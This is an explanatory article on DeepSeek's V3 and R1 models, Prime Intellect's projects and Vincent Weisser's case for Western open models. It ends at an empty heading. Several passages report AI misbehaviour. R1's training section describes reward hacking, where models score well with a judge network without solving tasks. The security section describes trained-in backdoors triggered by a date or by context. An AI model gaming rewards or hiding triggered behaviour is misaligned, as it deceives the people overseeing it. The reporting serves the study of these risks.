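# Vincent Weisser on DeepSeek and the case for Western open models

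## What did DeepSeek release, and who is Vincent Weisser?

Vincent Weisser is co-founder and chief executive of Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company that trains AI models and publishes them for anyone to use. The company first drew notice with INTELLECT-1, a language model trained on computers across several continents. Weisser believes the West needs its own open models. Much of the debate over that claim began with DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, which released two models in the winter of 2024–25 that rivalled leading American systems on many tests.

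DeepSeek published the weights of both its models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them, study them or train them further. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that make up most of a language model, and training adjusts them until the model produces useful text. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to the model, as OpenAI does with its reasoning model o1.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

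DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or a piece of one). This "mixture of experts" design divides much of the network into many small sub-networks and sends each token to a few of them, so training and running the model takes far less computation than its full size suggests. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the main run took just under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

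Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours in total, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure was widely repeated without its caveat. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that it excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation is a trial run that changes or removes one part of a system to see what the part contributes. The figure also leaves out salaries and data costs, because it is only chip-hours multiplied by the assumed rent. It is best read as the cost of repeating the final run for someone who already has the recipe, the data and access to the chips.

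### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and DeepSeek built it on V3's base model, the version not yet trained for conversation. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

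The work began with an experiment called R1-Zero, in which DeepSeek gave the base model no worked examples and used reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model made 16 attempts, or rollouts. Simple rules scored them: did the final answer match the known one, did the program pass its tests, did the reasoning sit between the required markers? The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then compared each attempt with the others on the same question:

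advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and the reward depends only on correctness, with 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. It also limits how far one update can go and penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

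If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. Guo and colleagues credit V3's occasional successes to its exposure to large amounts of mathematics and code, which is one reason to doubt that the method would have worked on every base model.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps without having been shown how. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge the model's work on reasoning problems because it had found that, in long training runs, a model learns to get high scores from such a network without solving the task, which researchers call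 reward hacking.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read. It mixed English and Chinese within a single solution, and it scored only 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general writing and question answering. To make R1, DeepSeek returned to the V3 base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of long worked solutions. The team selected correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero's output, then used human annotators and V3 to rewrite them in a more natural style. Training for readability initially lowered the AIME score to 59.0%. A round of reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language, raised it to 74.0%.

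DeepSeek next used the improved model to generate several solutions to each of a large set of problems and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added some 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks and fine-tuned on the combined set. In a last round of reinforcement learning, it added reward models for helpfulness and safety, but only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use made reward hacking more likely. This round greatly improved ordinary conversation, raising the AlpacaEval score from 62.1% to 87.6%, but had little effect on mathematics, where the AIME score ended at 79.8%.

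DeepSeek then used the same 800,000 examples for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. It fine-tuned six smaller models on them, four from the Qwen family by the Chinese company Alibaba and two from the Llama family by the American company Meta. The six range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Unlike R1, some of them are small enough to run on a good personal computer.

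The extended version of *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of all this at $294,000, again at $2 per chip-hour: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1. This excludes V3, the model both were built on, and the preparatory experiments on a smaller model. Adding V3's final training run brings the total to about $5.9 million, which still excludes the research behind either model. The two projects are hard to separate because DeepSeek had also distilled reasoning from an R1-series model into the conversational version of V3 before R1 was public.

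### R1 beside o1

DeepSeek chose to compare its model with OpenAI's o1. The scores below come from *DeepSeek-R1*, and the prices come from the release note from DeepSeek (2025) and OpenAI's *o1* page.

| | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
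| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| Price per million tokens of input | $0.55 | $15.00 |
| Price per million tokens of output | $2.19 | $60.00 |

The claim that R1 is "on par with o1" is fair for mathematics and contest programming, somewhat overstated for science questions, and wrong for factual recall. DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's published reports, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so differences of a point or less mean very little. Some outside evidence also supported the claim. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, in the ranking that corrects for length and formatting.

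The price gap was about 27 to 1 per token. The gap per answer may be smaller, because a model that reasons at greater length uses more tokens, and Guo and colleagues concede that R1 sometimes overthinks easy questions. But R1 would have to use about 27 times as many tokens to close the gap entirely, which is implausible. These prices also don't show what the service costs to run.

### Open weights, not open source

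DeepSeek's release note called R1 "fully open-source". The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. To meet it, a developer must provide the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to release data that it cannot legally share, but must describe it in full.

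R1 does not meet that standard. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index five days after the release, found that DeepSeek had disclosed neither its pre-training data nor its instruction data, and had published far too little code for anyone to repeat the training. They judged R1 "at best 'open weights'", a little more open than Meta's Llama but well short of OLMo, a model from the American institute Ai2 that comes with its data and code. They also complained that no outsider had reviewed DeepSeek's reports. The company partly addressed this in September by letting outside scientists question its models for the *Nature* publication, which AI companies rarely do, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* noted. Guo and colleagues also released samples of their reinforcement-learning and fine-tuning data, but not the full datasets,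 so R1 is still at best open weights.

DeepSeek released R1's code and weights under the MIT License, a short standard license that allows almost any use, including commercial use. It also expressly allowed people to train other models on R1's output. Blankvoort and Dingemanse reported a custom license on the weights, but that contradicts the release note. Their description fits V3, which according to SiliconANGLE (2025) had a custom license until DeepSeek released an updated version under the MIT License in March 2025.

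DeepSeek's release gives a company everything it needs to run, adapt or distill R1, but a company that wants to build its own equivalent of V3 from scratch gets only a detailed description of the architecture and no training data. DeepSeek also gives up control over how others use a model by publishing its weights, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further fine-tuning of a public model can undo its safety protections.

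### Weisser before DeepSeek

Weisser came to AI from decentralized science, a movement to fund and govern research through online collectives, often using blockchains, instead of universities and grant agencies. According to the biography in AI Engineer's *Vincent Weisser*, Weisser studied at CODE University of Applied Sciences in Germany, co-founded a startup called dex.blue, and worked on a fellowship and a prize around VitaDAO, a collective that funds longevity research. Weisser also led AI and ecosystem work at Molecule, a decentralized-science company, and in 2023 gave a talk called "Why Decentralize Science?" for the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit.

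Prime Intellect's other founder, Johannes Hagemann, had worked on training large models at the German company Aleph Alpha. He and Weisser introduced their company and its four-step plan in a signed post on 22 April 2024 (Prime Intellect, 2024). They would pool computing power from many suppliers, write software that could train a model across different kinds of machines in different places, and use it to train open models with outside contributors. They would then launch a "protocol" to give people who contributed computing power, code or money a share of ownership in the models and a say in their governance. Weisser and Hagemann wrote that the power to shape AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few".

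The ownership part of the plan conflicts a little with the openness part. If contributors are to earn money from a model, somebody has to pay to use it. The post proposed "programmable licenses" for this purpose, whereas R1's license requires no payment.

Weisser's own remarks from that week are more practical. Rowe (2024), in *AI startup Prime Intellect raises $5.5M to build high-powered, decentralized research platform*, reported his view that AI research had split between academics without computing power and large Silicon Valley companies working in secret: "There's no middle ground." Google had trained its Gemini model across more than one cluster, and Weisser took this as a sign that even the richest companies could no longer find enough computing power in one place. The seed round that *Fortune* was reporting raised $5.5 million, almost exactly what DeepSeek would later give as the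 cost of V3's final training run.

The commitment to open models, the worry about concentrated power and the bet on distributed training all predate DeepSeek's releases by at least eight months. The opponent at that stage was Big Tech, and neither the founding post nor Rowe's article mentions China or calls for specifically Western models.

### Why R1 became a story about the United States and China

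Timing contributed to R1's impact. OpenAI dates its preview of o1 to 12 September 2024 and the version that DeepSeek used for comparison to 17 December, five weeks before R1. R1 made the American lead look like a matter of months, much shorter than many people had assumed.

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800 for Chinese buyers under an earlier version of those rules, giving it slower connections between chips. Much of the engineering described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* is meant to hide the delays those connections cause. Some observers took a strong model trained on weakened chips as a sign that export controls were failing, and the $5.6 million figure, usually quoted without its exclusions, led people to overestimate the evidence for that view. DeepSeek was also not fully independent of American work. Guo and colleagues say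 they did not deliberately add synthetic text to V3's pre-training data, but some of the web pages in it contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and V3 may have learned from these indirectly.

R1's license also let American developers download the model and build businesses on it, while Chinese developers could hardly get access to o1. Anyone in the West who wanted to work from the strongest open reasoning model of January 2025, as Prime Intellect soon did, had to get it from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou.

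## What did Weisser and Prime Intellect say and do when R1 appeared?

By 20 February 2025, a month after R1's release, Prime Intellect and its outside contributors had used the model to write two million solutions to math, coding and science problems, and the company had published them all. Weisser's personal reaction is harder to document, because the record for these weeks consists only of one newspaper remark, one long podcast interview and a series of unsigned posts on the company's website.

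On 8 January 2025, before R1 appeared and about two weeks after DeepSeek-V3 came out, *The Economist* quoted Weisser as saying of control of advanced AI that it was "extremely important that it's not in the hands of one nation, one corporation". The founding post of April 2024 had expressed concern about large companies, so the mention of a nation was new. He was objecting to control by any single company or country, including the United States, not calling for the West to stay ahead.

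### INTELLECT-MATH and the o3 promise

Prime Intellect responded to R1 on 21 January, a day after its release, with *Distributed Training in the Inference-Time-Compute Paradigm* (2025). The post introduced INTELLECT-MATH, a 7-billion-parameter model for math problems. The team had done this work before it could read DeepSeek's paper, so the two projects are a rough check on each other.

Prime Intellect wanted to give reinforcement learning a better starting point. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign had recently built a math model called Eurus-2-7B-PRIME. They fine-tuned it on 230,000 questions with solutions written by Meta's Llama, then improved it with reinforcement learning. Prime Intellect kept the reinforcement learning the same but changed the fine-tuning. It had QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, solve problems from NuminaMath,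 a public collection. It kept the solutions that reached the right answer and fit into the 4,096 tokens the new model could handle at once, which left 733,000 questions with solutions. QwQ checks and corrects its own steps as it works, so the new model could learn to do the same from these solutions instead of having to discover it.

With this shortcut, INTELLECT-MATH caught up with Eurus after 47 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 592 for Eurus, and Prime Intellect said this cut computing time by a factor of ten. It isn't clear whether that figure includes the time QwQ spent writing solutions. The company called its model the best of its size at math "prior to the release of Deepseek-R1". The qualification matters because DeepSeek had released a distilled model of the same size the day before.

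Prime Intellect and DeepSeek both found that fine-tuning on good worked solutions before reinforcement learning makes a much stronger model, and that copying a strong teacher model works well even without reinforcement learning afterwards.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer and longer solutions as reinforcement learning went on, while INTELLECT-MATH's became shorter. Prime Intellect suggested that the algorithm or the fine-tuning data might be responsible, but didn't settle the question. The models' different starting points seem the more likely cause. After fine-tuning, INTELLECT-MATH's solutions contained so much self-questioning that they often got stuck in endless loops, so reinforcement learning had a lot of unnecessary text to remove. R1-Zero started from a base model that didn't have this problem. The 4,096-token limit probably also favored shorter solutions, since a solution cut off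 before its answer gets no reward.

Prime Intellect relied heavily on Chinese open models before R1. INTELLECT-MATH's base model and teacher model came from Alibaba, and its reinforcement-learning method came partly from a university in Beijing.

In the same post, the company promised to train "a fully open reproduction of o3" during 2025, using computing power from anyone who wanted to contribute. OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, but had not yet released it or explained how it was trained, so a "reproduction" could only mean a model with similar abilities. Prime Intellect acknowledged that this would take larger base models, more data and much longer training, possibly using more computing power than pre-training. It thought the training would suit machines in different places, because they would spend most of their time generating attempts and little exchanging updates.

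### Weisser on the closing gap

Weisser reacted most fully to R1 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*, a podcast episode in which Nathan Labenz interviewed both founders. Its directory entry, Castbox's *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI* (2025), gives a release date of 5 February, but they probably recorded it around 24 January. Weisser seems to refer to a claim by Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, as news from the day before, and TipRanks' *Musk and Scale AI's CEO Suggest that DeepSeek Has More NVDA Chips* dates that claim to 23 January.

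Weisser argued that R1 had closed the gap between open and closed models, that companies such as xAI and Anthropic were now behind, and that OpenAI's lead of one or two years was "gone". Labenz disagreed, saying the lead was "certainly down to months, not years". Labenz would still choose o1 over R1, knew that o3 was coming, and suspected that Google DeepMind and Anthropic had unreleased models at least as good as R1. Labenz had the stronger argument. R1 was worse than o1 at factual recall and arrived four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Weisser was also comparing R1 only with the closed models on sale, not with those still in development.

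Weisser also argued that the European Union's AI Act had only made life harder for small companies, and that the United States had been heading the same way under the previous administration. He said heavy American regulation would have pushed AI toward Asia "even harder" than was already happening, and gave DeepSeek as the example. This is the closest he came in these weeks to arguing in terms of national competition. But the biggest risk he named on The Cognitive Revolution was "full centralization of superintelligence by a few nation states and big tech giants", a description that would fit an American monopoly as well as a Chinese one.

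Wang claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, chips that American rules keep from China, and could not admit it. Weisser repeated the claim, adding "supposedly", as an example of how much computing power goes unreported. The claim is consistent with DeepSeek's technical report, which counts only the chips used in one training run. If Wang was right, DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence that a company can succeed without the restricted chips.

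After R1 appeared, Weisser predicted that reasoning models, agents and video would need far more chips, not fewer. That forecast also suited Prime Intellect, which had a marketplace for renting chips. He also said the company was looking into ways for people with idle machines to help improve R1.

### SYNTHETIC-1

The project that followed was more modest and would leave R1 itself unchanged. In *SYNTHETIC-1* (2025), published on 6 February, Prime Intellect invited people to contribute computing power so that R1 could write solutions to 1.4 million tasks. Those solutions would then be used to train smaller models, as in DeepSeek's own distillation. DeepSeek had published its distilled models but not the 800,000 examples used to train them, so a large public set would fill a gap.

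| Task | Number | Where the tasks came from | Check on R1's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 777,000 | NuminaMath, mostly high-school contests | Software compares it with the known answer |
| Coding problems | 144,000 | Public collections of programming challenges | The program has to pass tests |
| Software engineering | 70,000 | Real code changes on GitHub | A language model compares it with the programmer's version |
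| Science and technology questions | 313,000 | Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | A language model compares it with the most upvoted answer |
| Predicting a program's output | 61,000 | Programs written by language models | The text has to match exactly |

The coding figure is less impressive than it looks because it comes from about 36,000 problems, which the company rewrote so that most appeared in four programming languages.

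Software alone could check about 72% of the tasks, and another language model judged the rest. Reward hacking is less of a risk here than in DeepSeek's training, because R1 wasn't trained on the scores and the judge only sorted finished answers. Mistakes are still possible, since the most upvoted answer on a website is sometimes wrong.

Prime Intellect noted that DeepSeek had used "only 800k samples" for distillation and thought a larger set would probably produce better models. The two datasets weren't directly comparable yet, because Prime Intellect's 1.4 million items were problems, while DeepSeek's 800,000 were finished solutions.

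Prime Intellect released the finished set on 20 February with its *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025). R1 had written two million solutions, and about 900,000 of them passed the checks and went into a set for fine-tuning. That was about 50% more than the roughly 600,000 reasoning problems among DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. Some tasks didn't require a perfect score to pass. A program could fail one test in ten, and a solution graded by a language model needed only 90 points out of 100. The company also released the failed solutions, along with about 11,500 pairs of a good and a bad answer to the same problem, which developers can use to teach a model which answers to prefer.

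Volunteers supplied the computing power, and because R1 is so large, each had to provide a data-center machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Prime Intellect put the total contribution at 60,000 exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. An H200 can do roughly a million billion calculations a second, so the total comes to about 17,000 chip-hours, less than 1% of what V3's final training run took. At $1.49 an hour, the price of an H200 on the company's marketplace at the time, that would have cost around $25,000. SYNTHETIC-1 was a useful trial of pooling other people's machines, but it was very small by the standards of the companies Weisser hoped to rival.

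To test the data, the company fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 of the solutions. It clearly beat OpenThinker-7B, trained on 114,000 examples, which beat Bespoke-Stratos-7B, trained on 17,000. It did worse on Python programming contests, perhaps because SYNTHETIC-1 contained proportionally less Python. More data seems to help, although the three datasets also differ in content. Both rivals were other groups' attempts to distill R1, so these results don't show whether the larger dataset could produce better models than DeepSeek's own distillation.

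The company said it would next announce INTELLECT-2, a model of 30 to 70 billion parameters that contributors around the world would train with reinforcement learning.

### The February funding round

On 28 February Prime Intellect announced that it had raised $15 million in a round led by Founders Fund, a San Francisco venture capital firm, bringing its total funding to more than $20 million. The company appears to have rewritten the announcement since, so it is less certain how it described itself that day.

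A day later the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher reported the round in *Decentralized AI protocol Prime Intellect completes $15 million financing* (2025). It said the company was building "a peer-to-peer protocol focused on computation and intelligence" for collectively creating and sharing "sovereign open-source AI". By April 2026 the company's own page, *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025), still had its original date but no longer mentioned a protocol. It described a platform to "train, evaluate, and deploy agentic models", which carry out tasks with software tools.

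The investor lists are the best evidence of a rewrite. Both name the same people in the same order, with the same affiliations in brackets, but ChainCatcher's also includes Balaji Srinivasan, Brendan McCord and Sandeep Nailwal. Srinivasan and Nailwal are well known in cryptocurrency. ChainCatcher was evidently working from an earlier text by the company, though that could have been a separate press release. The older wording also fits what the company was saying that month, since its SYNTHETIC-1 announcement had promised a "trustless, peer-to-peer protocol". The newer slogan fits a later period, because Intel Capital used "The Open Superintelligence Stack" as a heading when it explained its investment in the company in 2026.

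The title of the company's January post is a smaller sign of the same change. The company's 6 February announcement called the post "Decentralized Training in the Inference-Time-Compute Paradigm", but its title is now "Distributed Training". This could be a slip, but "decentralized" is more closely associated with blockchains.

In a debate about China, "sovereign" is easy to misread as meaning under national control, which is how governments use it in "sovereign AI". In cryptocurrency circles it more often means independent of any company or state, and ChainCatcher's reference to collective creation suggests that meaning here. Neither version of the announcement calls for Western models. The April 2026 page mentions DeepSeek only as the source of the solutions in SYNTHETIC-1.

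### The forecast for DeepSeek R2

A Western framing does appear in an account of Weisser's 13 May 2025 appearance on the technology talk show TBPN, where he discussed the newly released INTELLECT-2. According to TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025), he described Prime Intellect as one of the few Western organizations closing the gap with Qwen and DeepSeek, and called Meta's Llama 4 disappointing by that standard. This account is a machine-written summary, so the wording may not be Weisser's, and it is not reliable in every detail. It dates the start of the company's largest data-generation run to the day DeepSeek "dropped", but Prime Intellect opened SYNTHETIC-1 to contributors 17 days after R1.

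Weisser also thought R2, the expected successor to R1, would come closer to the best closed models but would probably fall short of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's strongest. This was more cautious than his view in January, when he had said OpenAI's lead was gone, and closer to what Labenz had told him then.

DeepSeek gave its next releases other names, so the forecast can't be checked exactly. The company updated R1 two weeks after the interview. In December 2025 it released V3.2, again with open weights under the MIT License, as the programmer Simon Willison noted, and V4 followed in 2026. Willison judged the first V4 models to be almost at the frontier, roughly where Weisser had expected R2 to be. In August 2026, Shao and Graylin (2026) went further in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China*, writing that an updated V4 Flash outperformed "most top Western models", though a few closed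 models could still be ahead of it. Weisser was right about the direction, but "closer, but not quite there" was a fairly safe prediction.

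## Why does Weisser want Western open models, and what do security arguments say?

Weisser's argument for Western open models comes from several interviews, a conference panel and two public appeals that he or his company signed. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. No single company or country should control advanced AI.
2. Publishing a model's weights spreads control over it.
3. The strongest models are mostly either closed and American or open and Chinese.
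4. So someone outside China, and outside the largest companies, has to build strong open models.

### Would many superintelligences be safer than one?

In early 2025, Weisser feared that a few governments and technology companies would end up controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Others have argued that this concentration of power would also be unsafe. The venture capitalist Albert Wenger wrote in Continuations' *We Need Actually Open AI Now More than Ever* that the safest number of superintelligences is zero and "the least safe number is 1". He thinks capitalism and nationalism have made zero unattainable, so he wants as many as possible.

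Whether that is right depends on whether the systems can restrain each other. If there is only one and it or its owner goes wrong, nothing of similar strength can stop it. But if any one system could do irreparable harm before the others reacted, each new system adds to the risk. Suppose each has a 2% chance of causing such harm, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 18% with ten systems and 64% with fifty. Having many systems is a good defense against a would-be tyrant, whom rivals can resist, but does little against something like an engineered virus, which spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

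### How far do open weights spread control?

Nobody can take back a model that others have downloaded, and an episode in June 2026 showed why users care about this. A US export-control order restricted access to two Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5, based on users' nationality. The Next Web described the order as the first such measure aimed at specific AI models instead of chips. Anthropic could not practically enforce a nationality rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide, and later restored Fable.

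That year, Weisser discussed open models on a panel with Lucas Atkins, chief technology officer of Arcee AI, an American company that trains them. According to the write-up in AI Engineer's *Local Models* (2026), Atkins said the Fable restrictions had made businesses more willing to use Chinese open models because they could keep the weights. Atkins sells a competing product and gave no figures, but his reasoning is sound.

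Still, few people can run the largest open models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, as Krywko reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A data-center machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips, the kind SYNTHETIC-1's volunteers had to supply, has only about 1.1 terabytes of memory. In practice, publishing such a model gives control to hosting companies and other large users, a much wider group than one developer but far from everyone.

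Training a new model of that class is even harder. The ATOM Project, an August 2025 appeal for American open models, said this requires more than 10,000 leading chips and that top models usually come from teams of fifty to a few hundred people.

### Closed American models and open Chinese ones

The appeal's name stands for "American Truly Open Models". AI researcher Nathan Lambert first called the appeal the "American DeepSeek Project", as he explained in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*. Weisser is listed as a signatory.

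Its evidence supports most of the claim about closed American and open Chinese models. In July 2024 Meta's Llama 3 was ahead of every open Chinese model. By August 2025 Chinese organizations had made all of the top ten open models on LMArena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Models based on Alibaba's Qwen made up more than 40% of the new language models appearing each month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Llama's share had fallen from nearly 50% to 15% in under a year. But downloads and derivatives are rough measures of use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which expands on this data, calls the measurement of adoption "often opaque".

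In November 2025 the ATOM Project counted about 20 American labs releasing high-quality open models, roughly as many as in China, but many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licenses. OpenAI and Google now publish the weights of some models but keep their most capable ones closed. On the 2026 panel, Weisser named Nvidia's Nemotron and Arcee's Trinity as among the strongest open models outside China, but asked for someone to check that.

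Of those two examples, only Arcee is outside the largest companies, since Nemotron belongs to Nvidia. Atkins said Arcee had reorganized itself to train a 400-billion-parameter model in six months, with help from Nvidia and Prime Intellect, partly because customers worried about where their models came from.

Nvidia also has a stake in Prime Intellect through its venture arm, which joined the $130 million round described in Intel Capital's *Prime Intellect Raises $130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*. A year earlier, according to TBPN Digest, Weisser explained Nvidia's motives by saying it would rather sell chips to many buyers than depend on a few cloud giants that are designing their own. Prime Intellect helps companies adapt open models to particular jobs, so every strong open model gives it more to work with. Both companies therefore have a commercial reason to make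 the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

### A Western lead, or just more builders?

Opposition to concentrated power doesn't by itself justify a Western lead. Wenger's essay attacked Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to reach superintelligence first. If the danger is one nation controlling advanced AI, an American monopoly is dangerous too. DeepSeek did more to prevent such a monopoly by publishing R1 than most Western companies had.

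A better reason to build in the West is that the supply of Chinese open models could stop. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights by choice and could decide not to release their next models. Existing copies would still work but would soon be out of date. This is an argument for a second source, and a strong open model from France or Canada would serve as well as an American one.

Weisser's work fits that more modest aim. On the panel, he described Prime Intellect working with Nvidia and the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, to make Trinity, Nemotron and the Chinese model GLM cheaper to train and use. He also chose GLM-5.2 as his example of open models becoming good enough to support new businesses, which someone whose main goal was to beat China would probably not have done.

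The appeals go further. The ATOM Project asked for signatures "to ensure that the United States maintains its lead in AI". Prime Intellect also signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that calls for the United States to lead in building open-weight AI but does not mention China. The ATOM Project also warns that dividing money among smaller, widespread projects "will not be sufficient to build leading models". That is awkward for Weisser, who heads a company known for distributed training. But people often sign appeals without agreeing with every line, and Weisser most likely wants many groups to build models and accepts the language of national leadership because it attracts allies.

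### Are Chinese weights a security risk?

The usual worry is that the Chinese government could order a lab to train hidden behavior into a model that American companies might then build on. Lambert described this worry soon after R1 appeared, in Interconnects' *Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI*, and added that there was "absolutely no evidence of this to date".

Tim Fist (2025) of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told a House committee in April 2025 that a lack of evidence of a backdoor is not very reassuring, because nobody has a good way to detect one. Anthropic had shown that a developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a certain date or signs that it is running inside an American organization. Fist thought the danger was limited while people only chatted with these models, but expected it to grow as companies used them as agents,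 which carry out tasks on their own.

Shao and Graylin reply that if an American company runs a Chinese model on American machines, its data stays in the United States. That addresses the concern about spying through DeepSeek's own app, but not the concern about backdoors. Weights cannot send data by themselves, but an agent with a backdoored model and access to email or a company's code could do damage even on an American server.

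Choosing a Western model doesn't solve this either. Wherever the developer is based, outsiders can see every number in an open-weight model without knowing what the numbers do. Published training data and code would help more, which is a reason to prefer fully open models over merely Western ones. When a Western company fine-tunes a Chinese base model, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2, the new model may also keep whatever the original developer put in the base model.

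Lambert and Fist both wanted better American models. Lambert thought it would be "far easier" to encourage them than to stop companies from adopting Chinese technology, given how quickly American firms had begun offering R1. Fist suggested government prizes that pay out only if the winner publishes the result. He also thought the matter was urgent because large organizations take so long to approve new software that they may stay with whichever open model they choose first.

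Prizes alone would not pay for a leading model. Fist noted that the research agencies under the committee's jurisdiction offered just over $60 million in prizes in 2024, across all fields. Renting the ATOM Project's 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $175 million a year. Prizes make more sense for narrower goals, such as tools for finding backdoors, which Fist also proposed.

Building Western rivals is a better policy than a general ban, which would take away useful models without replacing them. But rivals only reduce dependence if they are good enough for people to switch. Restricting models of uncertain origin still makes sense for agents in power grids or military networks.

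### Proliferation and misuse

Other critics care less about who builds open models than about what anyone can do with them. In January 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that R1 guaranteed the spread of powerful AI because people would use it to produce training data for their own reasoning models. A month later, Prime Intellect was doing this with SYNTHETIC-1, and in *Import AI 399* Clark treated it as confirmation of his prediction. He also thanked Weisser for clarifying a point.

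Clark was right that R1 made reasoning data cheap, but SYNTHETIC-1 didn't show that the resulting models would be dangerous, or even better than R1. The same newsletter also described s1, a reasoning model whose training data came from a closed model instead of R1. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere built it by fine-tuning an open Qwen model on just 1,000 examples, with solutions written by Google's Gemini. It fell well short of R1 and o1, but it showed that developers can pass on a closed model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

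A closed developer can try to stop this. Zhou reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) that Anthropic changed its service in October 2026 so that users could no longer edit the conversation history, which made it harder to extract the model's reasoning. DeepSeek can't impose a similar restriction on R1, and R1's license allows distillation.

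Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case about misuse in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He wrote that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and that he had never advocated banning them. But he argued that it is very difficult to keep safeguards on an open model or monitor its use, and that nobody can withdraw it after release. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defense would take years even in the best case. He therefore wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

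The open letter that Prime Intellect signed concedes that developers can't control weights once they release them. Its signatories reply that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that many outside researchers will find flaws faster than one company can, and that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. Their argument is convincing for software, where a defender with a good model can find a hole and patch it within days. It is much less convincing for biological viruses, because a model can't speed up making and distributing vaccines nearly as much.

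The letter also favors protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is reasonable for a closed model, because the developer can change or withdraw the model after the first serious incident. For an open model, that is too late, because the developer can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can let people publish any open model they like and also deal with catastrophic risks. That seems right. The disagreement is about how soon the risks will be catastrophic. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reported in 2026 that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

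Fist had already doubted that tests before release would be enough, because some developer will publish a dangerous capability regardless. He proposed that leading American companies use their head start to warn the government and help repair weak software before everyone has the same tools. This plan depends on a gap between the best closed models and the best open ones. Weisser wants that gap to shrink, which would give defenders less time. On the 2026 panel he predicted that open models would stay close to the frontier and might catch up further if closed ones slowed down.

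Weisser's fear of concentrated power should still be taken seriously, since a monopoly on superintelligence might be as hard to reverse as the release of a model. But that fear conflicts with security concerns only over the most capable models. Testing those models before release for their ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks would affect almost nothing Prime Intellect has released.

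### Would chip controls do more?

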